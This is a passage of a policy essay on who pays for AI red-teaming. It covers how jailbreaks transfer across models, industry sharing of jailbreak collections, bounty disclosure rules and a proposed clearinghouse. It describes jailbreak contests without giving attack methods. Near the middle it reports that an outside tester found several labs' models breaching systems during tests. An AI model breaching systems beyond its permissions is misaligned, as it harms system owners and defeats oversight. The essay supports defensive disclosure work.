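Companies have their own reasons to leave testing to others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. If Anthropic pays to discover such an attack, its competitors could use it to fix their own models.

A company with a weak model has more to gain from a stronger competitor's testing than the competitor has to gain from the weaker company's testing. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less robust model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants may have developed some of them on other models first, which would make them look more transferable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same general pattern in the 2025 contest. It also found that models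 from one developer tend to share weaknesses, so a company that pays for a finding can get some of the wider benefit itself, through its other models.

Companies can benefit from one another's findings only if they hear about them. The UK institute was the main sponsor of the 2025 contest, helped calibrate the automatic judges and reviewed every appeal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others added to the prize pool, and Gray Swan says the co-sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks. That gave each of them a selective incentive to contribute, since a company that paid nothing did not get this access.

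In the later contest, each participating company received only the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. This leaves less for free riders, but a company may never see an attack on a competitor's closed model that would also work on its own.

Even a small group of sponsors can differ from Hume's two neighbours. Suppose a contest costs $300,000 and is worth $200,000 to each company. If there are only two companies, the contest needs both, because neither would pay the whole bill alone. If they split it, each comes out $50,000 ahead. With six companies, an equal split would leave each $150,000 ahead, but any two could still cover the full cost and profit. The other four would then each get $200,000 of value without paying, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

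The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has six members, which Meserole (2026), its executive director, lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The companies can learn one another's intentions far more easily than a thousand strangers could, but if one stops sharing, the other five can carry on. They are more like Olson's intermediate group, whose members notice when somebody stops contributing, than like Hume's neighbours.

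Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass outside reports to competitors. Forum members may still do so, since their exchanges are confidential and the Forum hasn't published how much they share. Many companies whose models have similar weaknesses aren't members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with some other developers. Four of the 13 models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena came from non-members.

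Even a small group may not act together in public. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, an outside testing company, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately, and Google was the last to do so. All four belong to the Forum, and they may still have exchanged information privately.

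### Telling every affected company

When companies don't pass reports on to each other, the finder has to contact each one herself. Suppose her jailbreak works on four companies' models, each report takes two hours, and only one company offers a reward. She has a private reason to write the first report but not the other three, even though they might protect just as many people. This would be true even if she were the only person testing, so crowd size isn't the main problem.

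Payment can even make it harder to share a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the non-disclosure agreements in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties leave it unclear whether a finder may tell another affected company. Anthropic's unpaid cybersecurity programme explicitly allows it. A researcher who wants all the affected companies to know might therefore do better to give up the money.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, reduces the work. A finder completes one form, which has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive it. Reporting to several companies therefore takes little more effort than reporting to one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends going further, with disclosure centres where companies could subscribe to reports on particular models, so that the finder wouldn't need to know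 which companies were affected.

A rule can get professional evaluators to do work that payment per finding doesn't cover. The non-profit Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish and follow such a policy. In it, Transluce promises to warn developers about serious security flaws before making them public. Volunteers haven't signed up to a standard like this.

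Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would assess jailbreaks, notify every affected company and pay finders from a fund to which participating companies contribute. To set rewards, those companies would need to agree on how serious each jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has made a start by proposing a common rating system, which also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easily people can use it.

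The fund would have its own free-rider problem. If the clearinghouse warns every affected company, each can get the warnings without contributing. If it warns only those that pay, it leaves the other companies' users exposed to a known fault. A government could avoid this choice by paying for the clearinghouse or requiring developers to contribute, much as Hume's magistrates could make everyone share the cost of a harbour.
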